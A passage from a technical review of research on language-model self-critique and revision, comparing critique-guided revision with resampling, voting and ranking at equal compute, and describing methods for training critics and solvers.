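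Even so, the shifts resemble the start of a revision. Maniparambil and colleagues counted how often the most probable next token after an error became a word such as "Wait", "But" or "However", looking only at high-content tokens. On the logic puzzles, this happened at 23.9% of those positions with a critique and 4.9% with the reference solution. With a critique, the rate after sound sentences was only 7.7%.

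### Resuming with the critique in view

Maniparambil and colleagues also tested on a small scale whether the critique helps a solver reach the right answer. They took 55 wrong traces by Olmo-3-32B-Think from 39 of the harder mathematics problems, 19 of which the model had failed in all eight of its earlier attempts. The model wrote a critique of each trace with access to the reference solution, and the researchers cut the trace at the first sentence the critique flagged. They then inserted the part of the critique about that sentence, along with "Wait, I should correct this reasoning," and the model wrote eight continuations. In the control, they cut the trace at a fixed depth and inserted only the "Wait" sentence.

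On the 19 unsolved problems, 4.3% of the continuations were correct in the control and 9.3% with the critique. Over all 39 problems, the rise from 10.9% to 13.4% was too small to distinguish from chance. If every problem counts equally, this implies a success rate of about 17% on the other 20 problems with or without the critique. The whole gain came from problems that the solver had repeatedly failed, as the earlier calculation predicts if misconceptions caused those failures.

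The test can't show which part of the critique helped, because the control changed both the location of the cut and the text. A fair test of the explanation would cut at the flagged sentence in both conditions and add the critique in only one. Backtracking from the true location had already fixed some errors without any explanation, so a better cut alone might produce a gain.

The cuts were probably not very accurate, though. In the wider set of harder mathematics traces, only 21% of this model's critiques quoted text within five sentences of a confirmed error. The gain therefore more likely came from the content of the critique than from the cuts, and some of that content may have come from the reference solution. An ordinary critic would not have the reference, so the result does not show that the model can correct itself unaided.

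### Revising on a different explanation

An ablation can also replace the explanation with other text of similar length, so that the solver has about as much to read. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) did this with questions about cause and effect in which the obvious correlation suggests the wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, got 170 of 1,360 wrong. GPT-4o then read each question and trace, without seeing the right answer, and wrote feedback for a second attempt.

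The causal critique pointed out problems such as a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and effect. The control critique was equally detailed but avoided causal vocabulary. Chang and Geng also tested shorter messages. They gave the solver every type of message for 49 questions it had answered correctly.

| Message to GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
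|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% |
| Control critique | 34.5% | 0% |
| Causal critique | 55.9% | 0% |
| Statement that the answer was incorrect | 81.8% | 30.6% |
| Causal critique with that statement | 84.7% | 10.2% |

The causal critique corrected 55.9% of the wrong answers and the control 34.5%, a difference far too large to be chance. But asking "Are you sure?" corrected 53.5%. The difference between the critique and the control is therefore better evidence that irrelevant feedback hurts than that a relevant explanation helps. A critique that discusses something other than the real flaw may give the solver a reason to keep its conclusion. The causal critique changed none of the 49 right answers to wrong ones, while the question changed only three.

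The last two rows show that an explanation can also help a solver keep right answers. The questions are yes-or-no, so a solver that learns its answer was incorrect can usually fix it by switching. With the bare statement, the solver corrected 81.8% of its wrong answers, and the causal critique added only 2.9 points. When the statement was false, the solver abandoned 15 of 49 right answers without the critique and 5 of 49 with it. In the earlier notation, the explanation barely raised *r*, the chance of fixing a wrong answer, but it lowered *h*, the chance of breaking a right one. The true-verdict experiment in the previous section could not have detected this benefit, because its loops never revised a right answer.

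The newer GPT-5.2 corrected 93.1% of its wrong answers with the causal critique and 92.1% with the control. This null result is hard to interpret because the model got about 99% of the questions wrong in this run, compared with 3.7% two months earlier on the same questions with the same prompt and scoring program. Chang and Geng suspect that the model behind the interface changed. There may also be a problem with its answer format, since it corrected 93.8% of its wrong answers when asked "Are you sure?"

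A second comparison, on a larger version of the benchmark, found a smaller effect. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 58.7% of 782 wrong answers with the causal critique and 52.8% with a control of the same length and framing. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with the causal critique (69.9% against 74.5% of 369 wrong answers), but the difference could be due to chance. When asked only "Are you sure?", GPT-4 Turbo corrected 5.2% of its errors, compared with 53.5% in the first comparison, so the value of any critique over a simple prompt depends heavily on the set-up. The causal content itself raised GPT-4 Turbo's correction rate by 21 points in the first comparison and 6 in the second, and neither comparison found a benefit for GPT-5.2.

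Detailed feedback made a much bigger difference in Chinese grammar correction. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.0 out of 100 without a critic, 18.5 with only the critic's verdict and 46.4 with its full critique. The full critiques also suggested corrections, and the critic had been trained on this task while the solver had not.

### Learning from critiques

A model can also train on critiques and then solve new problems without receiving any. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the content of the critiques matters in this kind of training. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers a problem. A larger model critiques the answer and writes an improved one. The small model then learns to produce the improved answer from the problem, its own answer and the critique. At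 test time, it receives only the problem.

For the ablation, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues made three training sets from about 10,000 problems. Only the critiques differed between the sets, which shared the same small-model answers and improved answers. The first set kept the original critiques. In the second, every critique was the sentence "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The third used real critiques of answers to unrelated problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs, with the untrained model for comparison.

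| Critiques in training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 50.6% | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.3% |
| Specific to the error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 85.5% |
| Generic sentence | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% | 85.7% |
| From another problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 85.6% |

Specific critiques beat the generic sentence by 1.5 points on MATH-500, 5.0 on AMC and 4.4 on AIME. These differences are modest, amounting to two of the 40 problems on AMC and a little over one of the 30 on AIME. The result was fairly stable across repeated training runs, but every run was tested on the same few problems. Training with the generic sentence still produced between 46% (AMC) and 69% (MATH-500) of the improvement over the untrained model, and most of that must come from practising on the improved answers.

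On GSM8K, the content of the critique made no difference. None of the three training sets changed the model's score by more than half a point, so there was hardly any gain for the content to affect. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues explain that the model was already near its ceiling on these grade-school problems.

Critiques from other problems did worse than the generic sentence on all three harder tests, and on AMC they left the model below its untrained score. Irrelevant feedback is a poor baseline because it does harm, as it did in the causal questions. On AMC, specific critiques beat critiques from other problems by 13.4 points but beat the generic sentence by only 5.0. The generic sentence is in effect a verdict, so the smaller figure is the better estimate of what a critique adds beyond a verdict. None of the three sets separates the effect of the location from that of the explanation.

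Training on explained mistakes is an older idea. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) mixed worked solutions with corrections that identified, explained and fixed a wrong step. Training on this mix raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.1% to 83.5% with the same number of training tokens.

### When learning and revising come apart

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in the same models. Llama 3 70B was trained to judge its own solutions and then revise them. One version learned to write a critique of each step. A second learned only to label each step, as in "Step 2 is incorrect," which keeps the location but drops the explanation. A third learned to say only whether the solution contained an error, which drops both. In the table, the first attempt shows what the model learned from training, and the change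 after revision shows the effect of its feedback at test time.

| Test | Feedback | Judgement accuracy | First attempt | After revision | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Written critique of each step | 72.2% | 57.6% | 57.8% | 0.2 |
| MATH-500 | Step labels | 63.8% | 50.4% | 52.6% | 2.2 |
| MATH-500 | Verdict | 63.0% | 51.8% | 53.6% | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | Written critique of each step | 92.3% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 1.6 |
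| GSM8K | Step labels | 89.5% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | Verdict | 88.0% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 2.0 |

The version with written critiques had the highest final accuracy on both tests. On MATH-500, it finished 5.2 points above the version with step labels, but it had already led by 7.2 points on first attempts. Training on written critiques made the model better at solving problems, while revising with them fixed a net of one problem in 500. The versions with only labels or verdicts gained more from revision on this test, though they started from a lower accuracy and had more errors left to fix. On GSM8K, the version with written critiques gained more from revision than the one with step labels and less than the one with verdicts, and all three gains were within a point of each other.

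False alarms probably account for some of the difference on MATH-500. The reported precision and recall imply that the written critic caught 74% of the wrong solutions and flagged about 28% of the right ones, while the critic with step labels caught 36% and flagged about 9%. Training on written critiques thus raised both *d* and *f* in the accuracy formula, and the extra harmful flips could have cancelled most of the extra repairs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an explanation helps a solver that has already received a correct verdict.

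The rereading scores do not reliably predict learning either. When Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles, ordinary reinforcement learning brought its accuracy to 50.9% on puzzles larger than those in training. Adding a training signal from the critiques raised this by 5.5 points. Adding one from the reference solution instead raised it by 5.8, even though reference solutions had scored close to zero for localization in almost every rereading test. Using both signals brought accuracy to 60.6%, so the critiques contributed something that the reference solution did not.

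## Revising compared with ranking and resampling at equal cost

Most of the experiments so far compare a revised solution with the attempt it started from. But a critique uses tokens that could have been used for more attempts, which also raise accuracy. Revision is worth choosing only if it raises accuracy more than using the same number of tokens to generate fresh attempts and choose among them with a vote or a verifier.

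### Counting the cost

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, use a standard estimate of the computation in a model call, which is two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes:

> cost of a method = sum over its calls of 2 × parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

By this measure, a critic one eighth the size of the solver uses one eighth as much compute per token. A verifier that returns only a score processes the solution and generates almost no tokens.

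Suppose the problem takes 200 tokens, every trace and critique takes 1,000, and the solver and critic are the same size.

| Call | Reads | Writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Critique | 1,200 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Revise | 2,200 | 1,000 | 3,200 |

A first attempt and four rounds of revision use 1,200 + 4 × 5,400 = 22,800 tokens if each prompt includes only the latest trace and critique. If every prompt also included all the earlier ones, the total would be 46,800, although caching can avoid some of the repeated processing.

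The table shows other ways to use 22,800 tokens. It uses the earlier rates: the solver is right 60% of the time, the critic flags 70% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones, and a revision fixes 40% of flagged wrong solutions and breaks 30% of flagged right ones.

| Use of the budget | Attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds of revision, stopping when the critic finds no error | 1, revised up to 4 times | 77% |
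| Best-of-N, choosing at random among the attempts the critic accepts | 6 | 82% |
| Majority vote | 19 | 81% |

Revision scores 17 points higher than a single attempt but lower than both alternatives. If the critic rechecked accepted solutions in every round, as the earlier formula for repeated rounds assumes, revision would reach 83% and roughly tie with them. The calculation treats all problems as equally hard and all fresh attempts as independent, which favors the alternatives. The vote reaches 81% even if all the wrong answers agree.

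The loop stops when the critic accepts a solution, so it rarely uses its whole budget and averages about 6,500 tokens. Sampling can also stop early. Drawing fresh attempts until the critic accepts one averages about 5,200 tokens and is right 82% of the time. Revision does worse here because a fresh attempt succeeds 60% of the time, while a revision of a wrong solution succeeds only 40% of the time.

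When verdicts are reliable, revision is the better choice on hard problems only if it is more than about 1.6 times as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt. Writing a critique and a revision uses 5,400 tokens, read and written, while judging an attempt and replacing it with a fresh one uses 3,400. If only written tokens count, the two methods use the same number, and revision needs only to be more likely to succeed. In practice the threshold usually falls between these two, because providers tend to charge less for reading than for writing. Revision is also slower, because its calls have to run one after another, while fresh attempts can run in parallel.

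In the earlier ten-step example, resuming at the first error made success 1.7 times as likely when the error was a slip, which only just justifies the compute used. When the error was a misconception, resuming with an explanation made success about 13 times as likely.

### One model as ranker and critic

GenPRM, the verifier that writes out its reasons before scoring each step, can rank solutions using its scores or guide a revision by giving the solver its written analysis of the steps it marked wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested revision on four sets of mathematics problems, with two solvers and three critics: GenPRM, the solver itself, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the model from which they trained GenPRM. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets.

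| Solver | Critic | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Itself | 48.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 48.9% | 51.2% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | GenPRM-7B | 48.9% | 53.8% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Itself | 42.4% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 42.4% | 42.3% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
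| Qwen2.5 7B | GenPRM-7B | 42.4% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 47.5% |

After three rounds, GenPRM's critiques raised accuracy by 6.5 points for Gemma and 5.1 for Qwen. The solvers' own critiques, over the same number of rounds, raised it by 1.9 points for Gemma and lowered it by 1.0 for Qwen, so extra chances to rewrite cannot explain most of GenPRM's gain. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better verdicts and how much from better explanations.

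Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy on AMC 2023 against the number of tokens used. A majority vote over more attempts did better than ranking with GenPRM when few tokens were used, but ranking did better when many were. This is probably because GenPRM's judgements are long, averaging 3,200 tokens for an AMC solution and 4,100 for an AIME solution. If a solution takes 800 tokens (an illustrative figure), one AMC judgement takes as many tokens as four more solutions. Writing a first solution and then judging and revising it three times would take 12,800 tokens, enough for 16 attempts in a majority vote but only three that GenPRM could rank.

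More of the compute budget can also go into checking. Judging each step eight times and averaging the scores raised GenPRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 75.2 to 80.5, but took eight times as much compute. More accurate verdicts should help both ranking and revision.

Zhao and colleagues did not test revision and ranking on matched budgets. Their compute curves compare only ways of choosing among fresh attempts, and their revision test counts rounds instead of tokens. They therefore show that one model can be used for both, but not which use is better.

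### Refining every attempt before a vote

Bilal and colleagues combine resampling with revision. The solver writes eight independent attempts and puts each through four rounds. In each round, the same model continues or rewrites the trace, critiques the result and then corrects it. The method then takes a majority vote over the eight final answers. It needs no separate verifier. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

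| Solver | Majority vote of 8 | Best of 8 by a reward model | Refine 8, then vote | Estimated cost, relative to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% | 34 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 6 times |
| Ministral 8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 21 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 23 times |

Refinement had the highest average for all four models, but it cost far more, with 104 model calls per problem against eight for the vote. Bilal and colleagues say they matched the number of attempts, not the total computation. The last column is calculated from their published cost differences, assuming eight samples cost eight times as much as one. For the same cost as refinement, the vote could have used between about 50 and 270 attempts instead of eight.

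More votes might not have closed the gap, since voting selects the right answer only if it is the most common one. On MATH-500, a vote among eight answers raised the smallest model's score from 26.2% to 29.4%, while refinement raised it to 58.0%. A gain this large probably comes partly from fixing answers that were unfinished or badly formatted at first, because later calls give the model more chances to state its answer.

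The ablation supports this suspicion. When the model corrected its trace without a critique, it still reached 55.6% on MATH-500. The next table gives the averages over all five benchmarks for the two models in the ablation.

| Solver | Majority vote of 8 | Refine without critiques | Refine with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.2% | 21.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |

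About two thirds of the gain over voting came without critiques. The critiques added 3.8 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one. Bilal and colleagues take this as evidence that a critique does more than increase the token budget. But leaving out the critique also removes 32 of the 104 calls, so the ablation does not hold the budget fixed. Several differences are also tiny. For example, the smaller model's rise from 0% to 6.67% on the 2025 AIME means it solved two more problems.

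The effect also doesn't follow model size closely. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 12.5 points over voting, by far the most, but the three larger models gained 4.5 to 7.4 points, with no clear order by size. Low initial accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either, because Llama started well below Qwen2.5-Math 7B and gained less.

A smaller experiment comes closer to equal compute. Bilal and colleagues varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds on the 2023 AMC. Ten attempts with two rounds take 70 calls, and five attempts with four rounds take 65. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 32.5% in both settings, and Ministral 8B scored 42.5% in both. With 40 problems, the experiment could easily miss a real difference, but it gives no reason to prefer more rounds to more attempts.

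Their worked example also shows how a vote can produce the right answer even when critiques lead a correct attempt astray. In a geometry problem with the answer 28°, the critique objected to an attempt that was already right and proposed an equation that would make the angle −34°. The solver rebuilt its argument and kept 28°. Another attempt was right after the second and third rounds but ended at 112°. The vote still succeeded because five of the eight final answers were right.

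### Selecting before editing

Critiquing every attempt is expensive, and a system can save most of that cost by selecting first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a critic to compare two responses and explain which is better, then tested whether its critiques helped a solver revise. The critic started from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. The solver was Qwen3-32B or Ministral 3 14B, and the 1,164 questions covered mathematics, programming and general requests. The procedure has four steps:

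1. The solver writes eight responses.
2. The critic finds the best one in seven knockout comparisons, and a runner-up in two more.
3. The critic writes a critique of this pair.
4. The solver reads both responses and the critique, then writes one final response.

In the last step, the prompt allows the solver to change only what the critique calls for and forbids it to answer the question afresh. If the critique calls for no changes, the solver returns the preferred response. This tests the critique more strictly than most revision prompts do, because they let the solver start over.

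The procedure takes 19 calls, ten of them to a critic with at most about a quarter of the solver's parameters, but Li and colleagues measured the gain against a single direct answer. Choosing the best of eight responses would probably beat that baseline without editing. To isolate the value of the edit, they would have to score the selected response before the solver changed it.

EnGRICH's critic produced larger gains than critics trained with three other methods in the same procedure. All the critics drew on the same eight responses, so this comparison is much closer to equal compute. However, each critic chose its own pair to edit, so a critic that selected better responses would produce larger gains even if its critiques were no more useful.

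### Why the methods can complement each other

In 2022, before current reasoning models, Saunders and colleagues compared critique-guided refinement with direct refinement and best-of-N on summaries. They found that larger models could use their own critiques to write better summaries. Summaries have no single right answer, so the result applies only loosely to reasoning.

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) trained one model to rewrite a whole draft solution to a math problem without feedback (global refinement) and another to revise it when told the location of the first error (local refinement). A reward model then chose among the draft and the two revisions. This combination beat either kind of refinement alone and choosing the best of three fresh samples, which involves the same number of solutions. It raised a Llama 2 13B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school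 math problems, from 53% to 65%. The comparison with fresh samples did not match compute exactly, because revisions read more text than fresh attempts and finding the first error also takes compute.

When revision and ranking are combined, ranking can discard a harmful revision, and revision can reach an answer that no sample contained. In the ten-step example, a solver with a misconception has about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one right solution in six fresh attempts, so even a perfect ranker can't succeed more often than that. An explanation that removes the misconception raises the chance that there is a right solution to select.

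Fresh attempts at a problem are often similar. Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions to the 2024 AIME by similarity and found an average of 1.2 groups among two samples and only about 2.5 among 32. These figures probably understate how much the solutions differ in substance, because the general-purpose measure of textual similarity they used may group solutions with different answers together.

Revisions in a loop depend on each other in a different way, because they all start from the same first attempt. A wrong approach that looks sound can persist through all of them, and a vote over successive revisions would then mostly count that approach several times. Refining separate attempts preserves more variety. After four rounds in Bilal and colleagues' experiment, between 80% and 97% of questions still had at least two different answers among the eight attempts.

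### When revision earns its cost

The choice between revising and resampling depends most on how hard the problem is for the particular solver. If fresh attempts succeed 60% of the time and verdicts are reliable, a revision in the token example would have to succeed 77% of the time to be the better use of tokens. If a fresh attempt succeeds only 5% of the time and a revision 20%, then with perfect verdicts and the same token budget, six attempts solve 26% of the problems and four rounds of revision solve 61%. Revision has this advantage on hard problems only if the critique makes success several times more likely, which a critic that shares the solver's misconception will not do.

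Information that changes the next attempt favours revision, but better verdicts alone do not. If the critic in the first example never made a mistake, four rounds of revision would reach 95%, while six fresh attempts would reach more than 99%. The planning experiments with GPT-4 fit this account, since a detailed message beat 25 fresh attempts only in Blocksworld, where it nearly determined the repair. When the verifier is poor, a majority vote is safer because it doesn't need a verifier. In Chen's doubtful AIME results, a vote over five samples nearly matched the full critique loop.

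A stronger solver can make repairs that a weaker one cannot, but it also has fewer wrong answers to repair. Revisions that turn correct answers into wrong ones can then cancel the gains, as may have happened with Critic-CoT's written critiques. In Bilal and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model showed a large gain, but most of that gain appeared without critiques, so it is not good evidence that weak solvers benefit most from them.

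A sensible system would therefore start with a few fresh attempts and stop if they agree, even though they will sometimes agree on a wrong answer. If they disagree, it could select the most promising attempt, generate one careful critique of it, and revise it accordingly. The verifier would then choose between the revision and the original. None of the three recent experiments compared such a system with plain sampling using the same number of tokens.

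## Training critics and solvers for revision

Revision is worth the extra computation only when a critique makes a correct solution much more likely. To improve those odds, researchers can train the critic to write more useful critiques, but then the critic has to run every time the solver does. They can also use critiques to train the solver, which may then do better without a critic.

### Learning to critique by imitation

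REFINER, from 2023, was an early trained critic. Its developers corrupted correct solutions with known types of error, such as a wrong number or a wrong operator in an equation. The critic learned to name the type of error and hint at its location, and the solver used this feedback to revise its solution. The developers knew the labels were right because they had inserted the errors, but the critic learned only about the types of error they had chosen.

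In 2024, Xi and colleagues built MathCritique-76k, a collection of 76,321 critiques organized around the first error in each solution. The roughly 15,000 problems came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. The procedure has three steps:

1. Llama 3 8B writes flawed solutions. Some are ordinary failures. For others, the model first solves the problem correctly, then either resamples from a chosen step at a higher temperature or inserts a specified kind of mistake at a known step.
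2. GPT-4o judges the solution, stops at the first error and explains it. Its prompt includes whatever the researchers know about the error, from a reference solution alone to the exact location and nature of the mistake.
3. Llama 3 8B revises each solution ten times with the critique in view. The critique stays in the collection only if more than three revisions succeed.

An 8-billion-parameter critic trained to imitate these critiques raised the accuracy of a solver of the same size from 17.2% to 24.3% on MATH and from 54.8% to 63.3% on GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter critic raised the solver's accuracy to 33.9% on MATH and 76.9% on GSM8K. The larger critic may have helped more partly because it could solve the problems itself, since critiques in this style can state the right answer, as the one on *x*² + 4*x* + 4 < 20 did.

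Imitation helped much less in a later experiment. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques by a larger reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, the critic's accuracy at judging solutions rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revision with its critiques raised the solver's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Tang and colleagues found that the critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and that it located errors without giving useful advice on fixing them.

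The solver was wrong 85.6% of the time, so if the test used the solver's normal mix of answers, a critic that rejected everything would have scored higher than 80.6%.

Imitation probably worked better for Xi and colleagues because they kept critiques that had led to successful revisions, while Tang and colleagues selected mainly for correct judgements. It probably also helped that Xi and colleagues' solver had practised revising on 8,000 examples. AIME problems are also much harder, so a weak solver may have been unable to use even good advice. Imitation can therefore produce a useful critic, but only if researchers first select critiques that help the solver revise.

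### Rewarding the revision

Reinforcement learning can build that selection into training. In RefCritic, the critic reasons privately, gives a verdict and writes suggestions. The solver, whose parameters stay fixed, reads the suggestions and writes eight revisions. The critic's reward has two parts:

> reward = judgement + λ × revision

The judgement part is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The revision part is the share of the eight revisions that reach the right answer, but it counts only if the solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. The table applies the formula to the divisibility problem with λ = 1 and invented success rates.

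| Solver's answer | Critique | Judgement | Revision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 (wrong) | "The solution is correct." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 83 (wrong) | "The solution is wrong. Check your arithmetic." | 1 | 1/8 | 1.125 |
| 83 (wrong) | "The solution is wrong. Step 3 counts the multiples of 6 twice." | 1 | 6/8 | 1.75 |
| 67 (right) | "The solution is correct." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 67 (right) | "The solution is wrong. Check your arithmetic." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

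With λ = 1, the specific critique earns a higher reward than the vague one, whereas with λ = 0 they would earn the same. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several critiques of the same solution and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so it compares critiques like these two directly.

Sampling eight revisions for every critique takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ = 0 and then for 300 with λ = 1. They also ran a control that kept λ at 0 for all 900 steps. The table shows the solver's accuracy after one round of revision.

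| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (first attempt) | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then 600 steps on judgement | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then 300 more steps on judgement | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or 300 steps on judgement and revision | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the revision reward, which added 1.3 to 2.1 points. The critic trained without this reward produced 76% to 86% of the total gain. Practice at judging seems to have made its critiques more useful, perhaps because the critic learned to reason at greater length. Its average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 over all of training.

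With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a stronger reasoning model, as both solver and critic, revision raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 49.1% to 56.3%. The 300 steps with the revision reward added 1.2 points on that test and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two. A majority vote over eight attempts, with no critic, beat one round of revision on all three tests, scoring 61.6% on the 2025 AIME. With the weaker Qwen solver, however, revision beat a vote of eight on every test. This fits the earlier calculation that revision helps mainly when fresh attempts rarely succeed.

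The reward also doesn't penalize the critic for giving away the solution. Tang and colleagues screened the imitation data for leaks, but during reinforcement learning a critic could solve the problem in its private reasoning and pass on the method or even the answer. Some of the gain from revision may therefore come from the critic getting better at solving problems.

### Judging well and helping well

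*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward for revision alone might be enough to train a critic, since a critic with poor judgement will also cause poor revisions. The test used GSM8K, with solver and critic both starting from Qwen2.5-3B, and compared three rewards based only on the solver's answers. The first gave 1 if the revised answer was right. The second gave the change in correctness, so correcting a wrong answer scored 1 and changing a right answer to a wrong one scored −1. The third gave 1 for a correction and 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right.

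None of the three rewards taught the critic to judge both right and wrong solutions well. With either of the first two, the critic became too cautious, and the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but fixed hardly any more wrong answers. With the third, the critic became too aggressive, and the solver fixed more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong.

The earlier illustrative rates help explain this behaviour. Suppose revision fixes 40% of wrong solutions and breaks 30% of right ones, while approved solutions stay unchanged. A critic that is unsure about a solution should flag it only if an error is likely enough, and the threshold is different for each reward.

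| Reward | Flagging pays if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| Judgement only | 50% |
| Revised answer right, or change in correctness | 43% |
| 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a preserved right answer | 13% |
| RefCritic with λ = 1 | 42% |
| Second stage of Critique-RL | 45% |

Under the reward for repairs, one repair counts as much as five preserved right answers. The critic can therefore increase its expected reward by objecting even when the solution is probably right, which matches its aggressive behaviour. The other two revision-only rewards share a sensible threshold for objecting. They differ only by the correctness of the original solution, which no critique can change, so their similar effects are unsurprising.

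The problem with those two rewards is more likely to be noise. At these rates, when the critic correctly flags an error, the solver fails to fix it 60% of the time. When the critic raises a false alarm, the solver keeps its right answer 70% of the time, so the critic isn't penalized. The rewards are therefore a weak and often misleading signal of whether the critic's verdict was right.

Critique-RL trains the critic's judgement first. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward only for a correct verdict. In the second, it receives 1 if the revised answer is right and another 0.2 if its verdict was right, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The solver was trained to revise beforehand and stays fixed in both stages.

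Xi and colleagues compared the result with CTRL, Xie and colleagues' 2025 method for training critics of program code. CTRL also uses GRPO but rewards only the revision. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Critic | MATH: accuracy | MATH: judgement | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: judgement | AQuA: accuracy | AQuA: judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – | 63.4% | – |
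| Imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

Critique-RL beat CTRL by 4.5 points on MATH and 6.4 on GSM8K, but by less than a point on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The comparison tests CTRL on mathematics, although its developers designed it for code. The first row shows results for a single attempt, so the differences between it and the other rows include any improvement a second attempt would bring without a critique.

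Better verdicts explain only part of the lead. Xi and colleagues also ran a test in which they supplied the true verdict, so the critic only had to write useful feedback. Assuming that correct solutions were left unchanged, the 7-billion-parameter solver repaired 18% of its wrong MATH solutions with the imitation critic, 22% with CTRL and 32% with Critique-RL. In the earlier notation, training raised *r* as well as improving *d* and *f*. This result and the RefCritic control suggest that a critic has to understand an error to judge it reliably, and that the same understanding improves its advice.

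The order of the stages seems to matter less than keeping the judgement terms in the reward. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter models reached 48.6% accuracy with the full procedure, 47.6% without the first stage, 47.3% without the judgement terms in the second stage, and 45.9% when training stopped after the first stage.

On MATH, a vote over revised solutions also beat a vote over three times as many unrevised ones. This comparison is fair if only generated tokens count. If tokens read also count, one attempt, critique and revision in the earlier example use 6,600 tokens, enough for 5.5 fresh attempts.

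### Training the solver on repaired failures

These gains disappear without the critic, because the solver doesn't learn from the critiques. Other methods train the solver itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers, a solver learns nothing from a problem it always fails, because every attempt earns the same reward. In these methods, a critique can help the solver correct one of those attempts, and the solver can then train on the corrected solution.

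The table compares four such methods. It reports each solver's accuracy without a critic, so these gains persist when the critic is removed. In an earlier ablation, the model trained with critiques in its prompt also kept its gain without them.

| Method | Solver | Training problems | Baseline | Test | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-in-the-loop | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K and MATH | Self-improvement without critiques | MATH | 20.2% | 31.3% |
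| Critique-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 mathematics problems | Reinforcement learning on answers | Eight reasoning sets | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| Critique-GRPO | Qwen3-8B | The same | The same | The same | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| InT | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | About 4,500 hard problems, 1,076 with a corrected step | Reinforcement learning on answers | Four competition sets | 32.0% | 34.9% |
| CriticOPD | Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-Math-17k | Ordinary distillation | Six mathematics sets | 50.1% | 54.7% |
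| CriticOPD | Qwen3-0.6B | The same | The same | The same | 34.8% | 38.9% |

The critique-in-the-loop method comes from the study that built MathCritique-76k. The solver makes up to ten attempts at each training problem, revises the wrong ones using the critic's feedback, and trains on all the correct solutions. It repeats this three times. Accuracy on GSM8K was 75.5%, compared with 64.6% without critiques. Also using the critic at test time added only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MATH, so training had already given the solver nearly all of the benefit.

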